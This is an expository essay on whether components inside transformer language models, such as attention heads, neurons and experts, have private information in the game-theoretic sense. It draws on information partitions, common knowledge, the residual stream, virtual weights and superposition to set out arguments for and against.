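# Whether components inside a neural network have private information in the game-theoretic sense

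## What private information means in a game, and how a transformer passes information

In game theory, a player has private information when they can tell apart situations that another player cannot. For example, a poker player sees their own hand but not the other players' hands, and a person buying health insurance usually knows more about their own health than the insurer does. Private information makes bluffing and signalling possible, and it has been a major subject in economics since the 1970s.

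A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of many parts that compute partly in parallel and pass on their results. These parts include attention heads, MLP layers, single neurons and, in many models, "experts". A group of parts that together carry out a recognisable task is called a circuit. A component is any of these, or any other part of a network that someone chooses to treat as a unit.

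Each component computes only from the inputs it receives, and different components receive different inputs. This raises the question of whether components have private information with respect to each other, in the game-theoretic sense. One view is that they do not, because a transformer's shared internal memory makes everything public. A rival view is that each component reads too little of that memory for this to be true. Some models treat components as players, and an objection to all such models is that parts of a single trained function have nothing to gain or lose. Much of this disagreement comes from loose use of the words "information" and "player", which game theory defines exactly.

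### Information partitions

Game theory describes what a player knows by which states of the world the player cannot tell apart. Let Ω be the set of all possible states. A player's information partition divides Ω into non-overlapping cells. When the true state is ω, the player learns only which cell contains ω. An event is a set of states, and a player knows an event at ω if the player's cell at ω lies wholly inside it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) established this framework for analyzing what players know about each other's knowledge.

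Suppose Alice tosses a coin and looks at it, while Bob sees the toss but not how the coin lands. There are two states, H and T. Alice's partition has two cells, {H} and {T}, and Bob's has one, {H, T}. If the coin lands heads, Alice knows this because her cell contains only H. Bob does not, because his cell also contains T. Alice therefore has private information relative to Bob, and he has none relative to her.

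Two players can also each have private information relative to the other. If Bob has a second coin that only he sees, there are four states, HH, HT, TH and TT, with Alice's coin written first. Alice's cells are {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}, and Bob's are {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}, so each player can distinguish states that the other cannot. In general, one player has private information relative to another if the first can distinguish at least one pair of states that the second cannot.

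New information splits cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through a case with three diners, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, any of whom may have barbecue sauce on their face, which gives eight possible states. Each diner sees the other two faces but not their own, so Cathy's partition has four cells, each containing two states that differ only in whether her own face is messy. Suppose the cook announces that at least one diner is messy whenever that is true. This splits only the cell in which Jennifer and Mark are both clean, because there Cathy learns that she is messy if the cook makes the announcement and clean if he doesn't. Her other three cells don't change, since in those she already sees a messy face.

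### Common knowledge and public signals

A signal can reach every player without being public in the game-theoretic sense. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else has. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Something known in this way is common knowledge, and a signal is public when it is common knowledge that all players observe it.

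Aumann gave a small example in which both players know an event that is not common knowledge. There are four states, a, b, c and d. Player 1's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, and player 2's are {a, b, c} and {d}. The true state is a. Both players know the event {a, b, c}, because it contains each player's cell at a. But player 2 cannot rule out c, and at c player 1 could not rule out d, where the event is false. So player 2 does not know that player 1 knows the event. In general, an event is common knowledge only if it contains every state that can be reached from the true state by moving through overlapping cells, alternating between the players. Here b and c can be reached from a, and d from c, so only the whole set Ω is common knowledge.

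*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) applies these ideas to networks of processors, and its vocabulary is useful for anything made of parts. It ranks four levels of group knowledge from weakest to strongest: distributed knowledge (what someone would know who pooled everything the members know), facts that some member knows, facts that every member knows, and common knowledge. These levels differ when processors have separate memories and exchange messages, and if messages can be lost, no number of them creates common knowledge. The levels all coincide when processors share one memory and their knowledge is based on its contents.

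Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, draw the same contrast for what players in repeated games see of one another's past moves. Under public monitoring, all players observe the same signal of what everyone did in the last round, while under private monitoring each player observes only their own separate signal.

### The information of a component

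Private information does not require a mind. Halpern and Moses ascribe knowledge to a processor from outside. In their definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which the processor would have the same view. The processor need not compute anything about its own knowledge or represent the fact in any particular way. Halpern and Moses call this one reasonable interpretation among several. For some purposes, it may be better to say a processor "knows" only the facts held explicitly in a designated part of its storage. The first interpretation is generous when applied to neural networks, because it counts a component as knowing everything that follows from its input, including things the component has no means of working out.

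In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen formulated a model that suits networks better than the usual game tree. A game tree sets the order of moves first and adds information afterwards. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), who rebuild game theory on Witsenhausen's model in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, point out that he reversed this by starting with information. The model has a set of possible states of nature and a number of deciders, each with a set of possible actions. A configuration lists one state of nature and one action for every decider. Each decider has an information field, which is a family of events about configurations that the decider can observe before acting. The family is closed under "not" and "or", so a decider who can observe an event can also observe its absence. A strategy is a rule that maps configurations to actions, and the action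 may vary only where the decider's field distinguishes between configurations. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2024) note in *Games in Product Form* that when there are finitely many configurations, a field is equivalent to a partition of them.

Fields cover actions as well as nature. Suppose Alice sees the coin and then says "heads" or "tails", and Bob hears her but does not see the coin. His field distinguishes her two words but not the two faces of the coin, so how much he learns about the coin depends on her rule. If she reports what she saw, he can tell from her word which face came up, but if she always says "heads", he learns nothing about the coin.

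Yüksel (2018), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, writes the model for deciders who act in a fixed order, which is the case that matters for a network whose layers run in sequence. Decider number *i* observes

$$y^i = \eta^i(\omega, u^1, \dots, u^{i-1}), \qquad u^i = \gamma^i(y^i).$$

Here ω is the state of nature, the *u*'s are actions, the function η describes what reaches the decider, and γ is the decider's strategy. For a neural network, ω is the input text, each *u* is a component's output, η is the wiring, and γ is the function that the component's weights compute. Once training has fixed every γ, one can substitute the equations into each other, starting from the first component, until each observation is a function of the input text alone. Two inputs belong to the same cell of a component's partition if the component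 receives exactly the same thing for both. One component has private information relative to another if, for some pair of inputs, the first receives different things and the second receives the same thing.

Witsenhausen's model also requires each decider to act only once. A person who acts at ten moments counts as ten deciders, even if that person forgets nothing in between. By this rule, a single attention head that operates on a thousand words of text is a thousand deciders with identical weights, each with its own information. A question about what information a head has must therefore specify the word at which it is operating.

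Yüksel observes that if everything each decider knows is common knowledge among the deciders, the system may as well be treated as a single centralised decider. A weaker condition, which control theorists call a classical information structure, is that each decider's observation contains everything that was available to those who acted earlier. Later deciders therefore know at least as much as earlier ones.

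### Three conditions

A difference in partitions gives nobody a reason to hide anything. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook, name two basic ingredients of incentive problems, decentralised information and conflicting objectives. Economists seldom list a further ingredient because people always have it, namely that the informed party could act otherwise. It is there in the foundations, though: in the game trees of the mathematician Harold Kuhn, as Heymann and colleagues recount, a point in the tree counts as a move only if it has alternatives. With components one cannot take this for granted. So there are three conditions to check:

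1. **Different partitions.** Some component can tell apart inputs that another component cannot.
2. **Alternatives.** A component could have produced a different output from the same information, and something selects among the possible outputs.
3. **Diverging payoffs.** What counts as success for one component differs from what counts as success for another.

Different partitions alone create only an asymmetry of information. An incentive to conceal or misreport needs all three, and the coin game shows why. Alice sees the coin and says a word, and then Bob, who cannot see the coin, guesses heads or tails. Bob earns 1 if he guesses right, and Alice earns 1 if he guesses wrong. If her word reliably matched the coin, he would follow it, and she would do better to say the opposite. If she always said the opposite, he would learn to reverse it. In the only stable outcome, Bob learns nothing from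 Alice's word, and each of them earns ½ on average.

If both instead earn 1 when Bob is right, Alice tells him what she saw and both earn 1 every time. Her information is just as private before she speaks, but she has no reason to lie. Decision theorists call people who have different information but share one payoff a team.

If the payoffs instead stay opposed and Bob can see the coin, Alice may still want to mislead him, but nothing she says makes any difference. Similarly, Laffont and Martimort point out that an employer could write a contract that perfectly controls a worker who has different aims but no private information.

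The remaining case removes the alternatives by replacing Alice with a lamp wired to a sensor so that it lights up on heads. The lamp's state distinguishes H from T, so by the definition it has information that Bob would lack if he could not see the lamp. But given heads, the lamp can only light up, so it makes no sense to talk about its incentives. The electrician who chose the wiring can have incentives, and may well wire the lamp backwards if they gain when Bob guesses wrong. This is why the condition on alternatives mentions something that selects among them. In a trained network, the obvious candidate is the training procedure, but whether selection by training is enough to make a component a player is one of the points in dispute.

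The conditions are necessary for an incentive to mislead but not sufficient, since honest reporting can still be the best policy when payoffs differ only slightly. Missing information is also not a sign of concealment. If Alice and Bob share a payoff but she can send only one word about ten coins, Bob will not learn about most of them, even though Alice has no reason to hide them.

### How a transformer works

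A transformer language model predicts what comes next in a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. From then on, the model holds one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

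The model then applies a series of blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Both kinds of layer "read" the stream by multiplying its vector by a matrix of input weights, and "write" to it by adding a new vector. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

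Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with four weight matrices. A head computes a query at the receiving position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query and a key measures how well they match, which determines how much weight the head gives to that key's position. The weights add up to one. The head then averages the values according to those weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. In the sentence "Marie put down her glass because she was tired", a head operating at "she" might give most of its weight to "Marie" and copy across something about who is meant. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this operation are separable, since queries and keys determine where information comes from, while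 values and outputs determine what information moves. They also show that the heads in a layer work independently, running in parallel and adding their outputs together.

An MLP layer processes each position separately, so it moves no information between them. It multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix to produce values for a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each value and projects the result back down into the stream.

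Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$ when it enters a block, and $x_i'$ for the stream when it leaves. If one ignores a rescaling step that most models apply before each read, the update is

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sum_{h} W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j, \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The sum over $h$ runs over the heads, and $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are head $h$'s value and output matrices. At position $i$, head $h$ gives position $j$ the weight $A^h_{ij}$, which depends on the query at $i$ and the keys at all positions up to $i$. Because $j \le i$, no position receives anything from later in the text. The equation only adds to $x_i$, so whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

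Many large models replace the single MLP in some or all blocks with a set of parallel ones, the experts, and add a router. The router is a small learned function that scores the experts on the basis of the stream vector at a given position. The model then runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by the scores:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{e \in S(x)} g_e(x)\, E_e(x),$$

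where $S(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_e$ is the function that expert $e$ computes and $g_e(x)$ is its weight. The purpose is economy, as a model can hold far more weights than it uses on any one token. An expert outside $S(x)$ receives nothing at all at that position, and neighbouring words in a sentence often go to different experts.

All these matrices start out as random numbers. Training shows the model a great quantity of text and scores its predictions with a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

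$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta).$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, *L* for the loss and α for the step size. Training adjusts every head, MLP, expert and router to reduce the same number, *L*. Designers of models with experts often add a term to the loss that encourages even use of the experts, and later stages of training may replace text prediction with a reward for good answers. In both cases, training still adjusts the weights to improve a single total. After training, the weights are fixed, so each component computes a fixed function of its input.

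### What reaches a component

A component's partition is defined by what reaches it, which can mean either the whole vector it receives or only what passes through its input weights. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. One number records whether a text is in French or English, and the other whether its subject is singular or plural, so there are four kinds of input. One component has input weights that respond only to the number for language, and another has weights that respond only to the number for singular or plural. If we count only what passes through the input weights, the two components are like Alice and Bob with a coin each, and both have private information. If we count the whole vector, both have the same partition, which separates all four kinds of input, and neither has private information.

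Real transformers present the same choice on a larger scale. A component's read-out is the part of the stream that its input weights respond to. An attention head's read-out is small. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands. Two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that don't overlap, in which case they don't interact. For any pair of layers, multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. Space in the stream is also scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in the later layers. This suggests that many signals must share the same dimensions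 in overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition.

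## The view that a shared stream makes internal information public

Private information inside a transformer seems to disappear if a component's information includes the whole vector that reaches it. Components at the same depth and position receive the same vector, and later ones receive that vector plus whatever other components have added since. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) states that any signal a component adds to the stream persists, and that all later layers can read, transform or amplify it. On this view, the stream resembles the shared memory that Halpern and Moses describe, in which the different levels of group knowledge coincide.

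### The stream as a communication channel

This picture comes from Elhage and colleagues. Researchers often called the vectors inside a transformer "embeddings", which suggests that each vector stands for its own token. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens too. They worked out the details only for models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but larger transformers have the same additive structure. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) state in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that in most current language models, the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

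Persistence follows from the way layers update the stream. At a given position, the stream entering layer $\ell$ is

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c,$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the original token vector and $\Delta_c$ is what component $c$ wrote. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 detects that a text is in French and writes $4w$, where $w$ is a direction of length one. A neuron in a later layer multiplies the stream by its own input weights $r$, which gives

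$$r \cdot x^{(\ell)} = 4\,(r \cdot w) + r \cdot (x^{(\ell)} - 4w).$$

If $r \cdot w$ is 0.5, the French signal adds 2 to that neuron's input. It adds the same amount whether the neuron is in layer 4 or layer 40, because the layers in between only add terms to the sum. The neuron in layer 3 cannot send its vector to only some of the later layers.

A signal in the stream can be weakened or erased before a later component reads it. Most models rescale the stream before each read. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, most of this step folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single factor that reweights the contributions. The French signal may therefore count for less in layer 40 if the stream has grown, but it is still there. A later component can also erase a signal. If a neuron in layer 12 responds to $w$ and writes $-4w$, layers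 13 and above receive no French signal from this source. Elhage and colleagues found hints of such "memory management". Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read. They add that such components may delete information only under certain conditions.

Some signals in real models cross several layers. For example, the sentence "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, one head in layer 3 marks the second "Tom" as a repeated name. The mark has to persist through layers 4 to 6 before a head in layer 7 reads it and carries it to the last position. A head in layer 9 then uses the mark there to form its query, which directs its attention towards the other name. Merullo,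 Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used this chain to test whether the weights alone reveal such connections, and found positive evidence for both links.

### Virtual weights

In the French example, $r \cdot w$ is a virtual weight in its simplest form. For two whole MLP layers, the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights multiply to give a matrix of virtual weights, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a later neuron. On a particular text, an earlier unit's influence on a later one is the earlier unit's activation times the virtual weight between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to draw graphs of how a model reaches an answer. An earlier component can affect an attention head through the head's queries, keys or values (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026).

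To compare pairs of components, Elhage and colleagues reduced each product to one number, the composition score:

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}.$$

Here $W$ is the matrix the earlier component writes with, $R$ is the matrix the later one reads with, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 0 if the later component responds to none of the directions the earlier one writes in. It reaches 1 only if each uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

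Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a two-layer model. At each position, one first-layer head writes which token came just before. Second-layer "induction heads" read this information when computing their keys, which lets them find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Their first diagram, which was affected by a software error, showed almost no other links between heads. The corrected version shows more composition, including another first-layer head that two of the induction heads also use.

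In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) computed the score for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights. GPT-2 small alone has about 630 million such pairs. If the two components' directions were random relative to each other, the average of $C^2$ would equal one divided by the number of dimensions in the stream, so Wang could test each pair against chance. Some of the results support the view that the stream makes information public. In GPT-2 small, the heads and neurons of every layer read the token embeddings more strongly than expected by chance, and the first two layers contain mostly "broadcasting" heads, whose output many later heads read.

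Other results count against this view. Depending on the model, the alignment of 70 to 89 percent of head pairs is more than two standard deviations from chance, but many of these pairs are less aligned than chance. In GPT-2 small, this is true of 65 percent of the pairs in which one head's output could feed another's values. The later head in those pairs reads little of what the earlier one writes, even though the vector reaches it. Wang cautions that the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic".

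### Determinism and reconstruction

Another argument that internal information is public is that the input text and the weights fully determine every activation. A component has no random source of its own and no separate access to the world. Chance usually enters only when the model samples the next token, which then becomes part of the input for the next step. Anyone who knew the text and the weights could therefore work out everything that any component computes.

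Determinism alone does not make anything public, since a poker hand is also a deterministic function of the order of the deck. The argument needs each component's input to reveal the text, and there is a theorem to this effect. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer, different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. The proof has three steps:

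1. A transformer built from smooth functions depends smoothly on its weights, in a sense strong enough that any two given texts either produce the same vector for all weights or do so only on a set of weights with zero volume.
2. Some setting of the weights separates the two texts, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one.
3. A step of gradient descent does not squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so training preserves the result.

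The theorem does not cover weights rounded to low precision or activation functions with sharp corners. However, Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They also checked individual layers in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, and the vectors stayed clearly apart.

The strongest formal argument for the publicity view starts from the premise that the vector at the last position is different for every text. If so, any component that receives the whole vector can distinguish all possible texts. No other component can then have private information relative to it, because the text determines everything else in the network.

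The conclusion depends on a generous sense of "knowing", in which a component knows whatever follows from its input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) observes that recovery has a single correct answer but is hard to compute efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm tries candidate tokens one at a time until the resulting vector matches. It also needs the vectors at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. A neuron that takes one weighted sum cannot carry out such a search. The theorem also concerns the last position, and vectors at earlier positions carry no information about later text.

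The case of MLP layers does not depend on reconstruction. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer's input matrix has 3,072 rows. If 768 of those rows are linearly independent, as they are in almost any matrix of that shape, two different stream vectors always give the layer's neurons different inputs. The layer then reads the whole stream, so the wide and narrow definitions of what reaches it agree. This applies to the layer as a unit, but not to a single neuron, which receives only one number, or to an attention head, which reads far fewer dimensions than the stream has.

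### Joint training as a common prior

A signal is of little use to a receiver who doesn't know how the sender chose it. In the coin game, Bob learns from Alice's word only if he knows her rule. Game theorists usually assume that players have a common prior, meaning they agree on how probable each state is before anyone receives information. They also usually assume that in equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. On the publicity view, training takes the place of both assumptions by adjusting components to one another.

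The gradients show how this happens. Let a neuron with activation $a$ write $a\,w$, and let a later neuron with input weights $r$ receive the input $h = r \cdot x$. The parts of the gradient that pass through this connection are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,(a\,w + \dots),$$

where the dots stand for the rest of the stream. The update to the earlier neuron's output weights therefore points along the later neuron's input weights or directly against them, and the update to the later neuron's input weights contains a multiple of $w$. Each adapts to the other, although neither has any access to the other's weights while the model runs.

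Wang's measurements fit this account. Before training, 2 to 3 percent of pairs lay more than two standard deviations from chance on either side. In two models from the Pythia family, which has public snapshots from throughout training, 61 to 84 percent of the links into queries and keys were above chance within the first thousand steps, and none were below it. Pairs that avoid each other appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and became more common until the end of training. Individual neurons adapt as well. After scaling each neuron's weights in GPT-2 small to length one, Wang counted 140,927 neuron pairs with a virtual weight of at least 0.2 in absolute value, while random directions would produce about 14.

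The analogy with a common prior is imperfect. Training fits a component to what the others usually write on text like the training data, and the fit may fail on unfamiliar text. The late growth of avoidance also means that mutual adaptation does not always increase sharing.

### Weights as hidden types

A critic could answer that no component can observe another's weights. The weights would then be like what game theorists call a player's type, meaning private characteristics such as how much a bidder values a painting. A head's weights determine how it responds to everything it receives, and they never appear in the stream. Some facts about them don't affect the stream at all. Wang notes that one can rotate a head's internal coordinates without changing anything it writes, provided the matrices on both sides of the rotation compensate.

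The reply is that a type is private information only if it could have been different. A bidder's valuation is private because the other bidders cannot tell which of several possible valuations is the true one. In a trained network, the possible states are the possible input texts, and the weights are the same in all of them. By the formal definition, every player knows a fact that holds in every state, because the set of states where it holds contains every cell of every player's partition. In practice, training has already adapted the other components to these particular weights. The head's internal rotation affects nothing outside the head, so other components have nothing to adapt to.

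This reply works as long as nobody changes the weights. Suppose an engineer edits one head after training so that it writes the French signal for Spanish texts. Later components would respond to the signal as they did before, and so would process Spanish texts as French. To describe this case, the set of states must include both versions of the head, and the weights then behave like a hidden type. The same is true, to a smaller degree, at every training step, when components adapt to weights that are about to change. Whether weights count as private information therefore depends on whether the game covers only one trained model processing texts or also includes changes to the model.

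### Activations that never reach the stream

Components also do not write out some of what they compute, and this information is lost once they finish. An attention head calculates a weight for every earlier position but writes only a combined vector. If the same name occurs at two positions and the head's values there are identical, attending to either one produces the same output. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 hidden values into a 768-dimensional output, so changes to the hidden values along at least 2,304 directions do not change the output. In models whose neurons replace negative inputs with zero, a neuron writes nothing whether its input is −1 or −5.

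However, a component computes its hidden activations from the stream, so they contain no information that was not already in its input. Other components at the same depth and position receive the same vectors. Hidden activations can therefore be private only in the sense that one component computes something that others could have computed but did not.

Information that stays inside a component may not matter. If a component's hidden activations differ between two inputs, the difference enters the stream when its outputs differ too. When its outputs are the same, nothing later in the network can depend on that difference through this component. Similarly, a player who notices something that affects neither their own move nor anyone else's may have private information by the strict definition, but cannot use it to bluff. It seems reasonable to ignore such information when analyzing incentives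 within a fixed network. It is harder to ignore over the course of training, because a change to the component's output weights could cause the component to write the difference to the stream.

The argument also depends on the stream being the only channel. Liang and colleagues leave open how far their account applies to architectures with several streams, or to those in which one layer reuses another's keys and values. In the second kind, something one layer computes can reach a later layer without entering the stream.

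### Available to all and observed by all

Even if every component could use a signal, they may not all observe it, which leaves a gap in the case for publicity. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes an extreme, artificial example. The model has several specialised modules and a small shared workspace, whose contents are broadcast to every module in the next round of processing. One module could read all the records needed for an answer, so the task did not require the modules to exchange anything. Setting the broadcast to zero changed none of the model's 2,048 test outputs, and neither did replacing it with a broadcast recorded on a different input. The model isn't an ordinary transformer, and its design made the broadcast unnecessary, but it shows that every module can receive a signal without any of them using it.

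The same gap can occur with virtual weights in transformers. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and calculated the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score for "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. They attribute such weights to interference, a side effect of passing many connections through a narrow stream. Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. In a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same research group had found that many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connected were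 never active together.

Anyone who holds that the stream makes information public therefore has to show that later components respond to what earlier ones write, not just that the vector reaches them. For a signal along $w$ and each later component with input matrix $R$, $Rw$ must be large enough to stand out from everything else in the stream and change what the component does. If only half of the later components respond this way, the signal is public within that half at most.

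## The view that limited reading and superposition create private information

The whole vector at a position reaches every component there, but each component can respond only to what passes through its input weights. The opposing view therefore treats this read-out as all that the component observes. Similarly, a juror who understands only one of the languages spoken in court misses some of the testimony, even though all of it is given in public. Components with different read-outs then have different information partitions, so some can distinguish inputs that others cannot.

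### What a read-out leaves out

A component's input weights form a matrix $R$ that multiplies the stream vector. Two vectors $x$ and $x'$ give the component the same read-out whenever

$$R(x - x') = 0.$$

The differences that satisfy this equation make up the null space of $R$. If the stream has $d$ dimensions and $R$ has rank $r$, meaning it reads $r$ independent directions, the null space has $d - r$ dimensions. With a larger null space, $R$ maps more vectors to the same output, which makes the partition coarser.

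In GPT-2 small, a head's query matrix has rank at most 64. At least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions therefore have no effect on the query, and one could add any vector from them to the stream without changing where the head looks from that position. The same limit applies separately to keys and to values. Even if the three matrices read entirely different directions, the head would respond to at most 192 dimensions at its own position and ignore at least 576. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, write the raw attention score between a receiving position $d$ and a source position $s$ as

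$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

In GPT-2 small, Ω has 768 rows and 768 columns, but its rank is still at most 64.

One component has private information relative to another if some difference between vectors lies in the second component's null space but not in the first's. If two heads have query matrices of rank 64, each responds to some direction that the other ignores, unless both read the same 64-dimensional subspace. By this definition, heads normally have private information relative to each other.

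This argument has a gap because it concerns possible vectors, while the partitions defined earlier group input texts. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. A reading direction picked at random then almost surely gives each of those vectors a different number. With exact arithmetic, even a single neuron's input would probably differ between any two texts, so a narrow read-out would merge none of them.

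The view therefore needs a limit on precision, which computer number formats provide. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so a neuron whose input has this format sorts all possible texts into at most 65,536 cells. In practice the limit is tighter, because a difference in the sixth decimal place seldom changes what a component does. It is more useful to treat two inputs as alike to a component if their read-outs agree after rounding to the precision that affects its output.

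### The size of the unit

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small can read all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, but each of its neurons responds to only one direction. Similarly, each attention head's queries can cover only 64 dimensions, but the 12 heads in a layer can together cover all 768.

Whether a component lacks information depends on where one draws its boundary. A neuron lacks information that its layer has. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the layer has distributed knowledge, which is what its neurons would know if they pooled their information. But the neurons in a layer run in parallel and exchange nothing before they write their outputs, so it may be misleading to say that the layer "knows" something that no single neuron knows.

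This problem seldom arises in game theory, because each person is an obvious unit. In a network, the unit has to be specified before it can be said to have private information. A head is a more natural unit than an arbitrary group of neurons, since all its query and key dimensions contribute to one set of attention weights. But a head may still be too large a unit. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) cites an experiment in which one head carried out several independent computations, which the experimenters could switch on or off separately by intervening along single directions.

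### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition adds another source of confusion, because even the direction a component does read may carry several features at once. The smallest example has three features and a stream of two dimensions. Let the features write along directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

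If the features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the stream vector is $x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3$. A component that reads along $w_1$ receives

$$x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3.$$

The last two terms are interference. Because of them, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0) both give a reading of 0.5, so the component's reading cannot distinguish a strong feature 1 with feature 2 from a weak feature 1 alone. A component that reads along $w_2$ receives 0.5 in the first case and −0.25 in the second, so its reading does distinguish them.

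If each feature is either on or off, there are eight possible states:

| Features on | Reading along $w_1$ | Reading along $w_2$ | Reading along $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The component that reads along $w_1$ cannot distinguish "only 2" from "only 3", but the one that reads along $w_2$ can. The component on $w_2$ cannot distinguish "only 1" from "only 3", but the component on $w_1$ can. Each therefore has private information relative to the other, although both receive the same vector.

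The states "none" and "all" are a different case. The three directions add up to zero, so both states produce the same stream vector, and no component could tell them apart however it read the vector. This kind of loss is public noise. It coarsens every component's partition in the same way, so it creates no asymmetry between them.

Other input weights would change which states a component confuses. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction $a_j$ along which a network stores feature $j$ from the direction $b_i$ that a reader uses to recover feature $i$. The reading is then

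$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. In their example, a network stores "cat" and "happy" along overlapping directions, yet two readers recover both features perfectly, because each reads at right angles to the feature it should ignore. This is impossible with three features in two dimensions. Since $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$, a reader that gives feature 1 a weight of 1 must give features 2 and 3 weights that add up to −1. It can ignore feature 2 completely, but then feature 3 counts in full, with the opposite sign.

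The example also shows that interference may do little harm. In seven of the eight states, a neuron that fires when its reading along $w_1$ exceeds 0.25 correctly indicates whether feature 1 is on. It fails only when all three features are on, and that error comes from public noise. The neuron lacks information about features 2 and 3 but may not need it.

### Crowding at larger scale

Real streams have far more room. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), when $k$ features are active at once in a stream of $d$ dimensions, the interference for a single reader is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 20 active features in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.16, against a signal of 1. Keeping errors low for every reader of the same stored vector is harder, because the interference differs from reader to reader.

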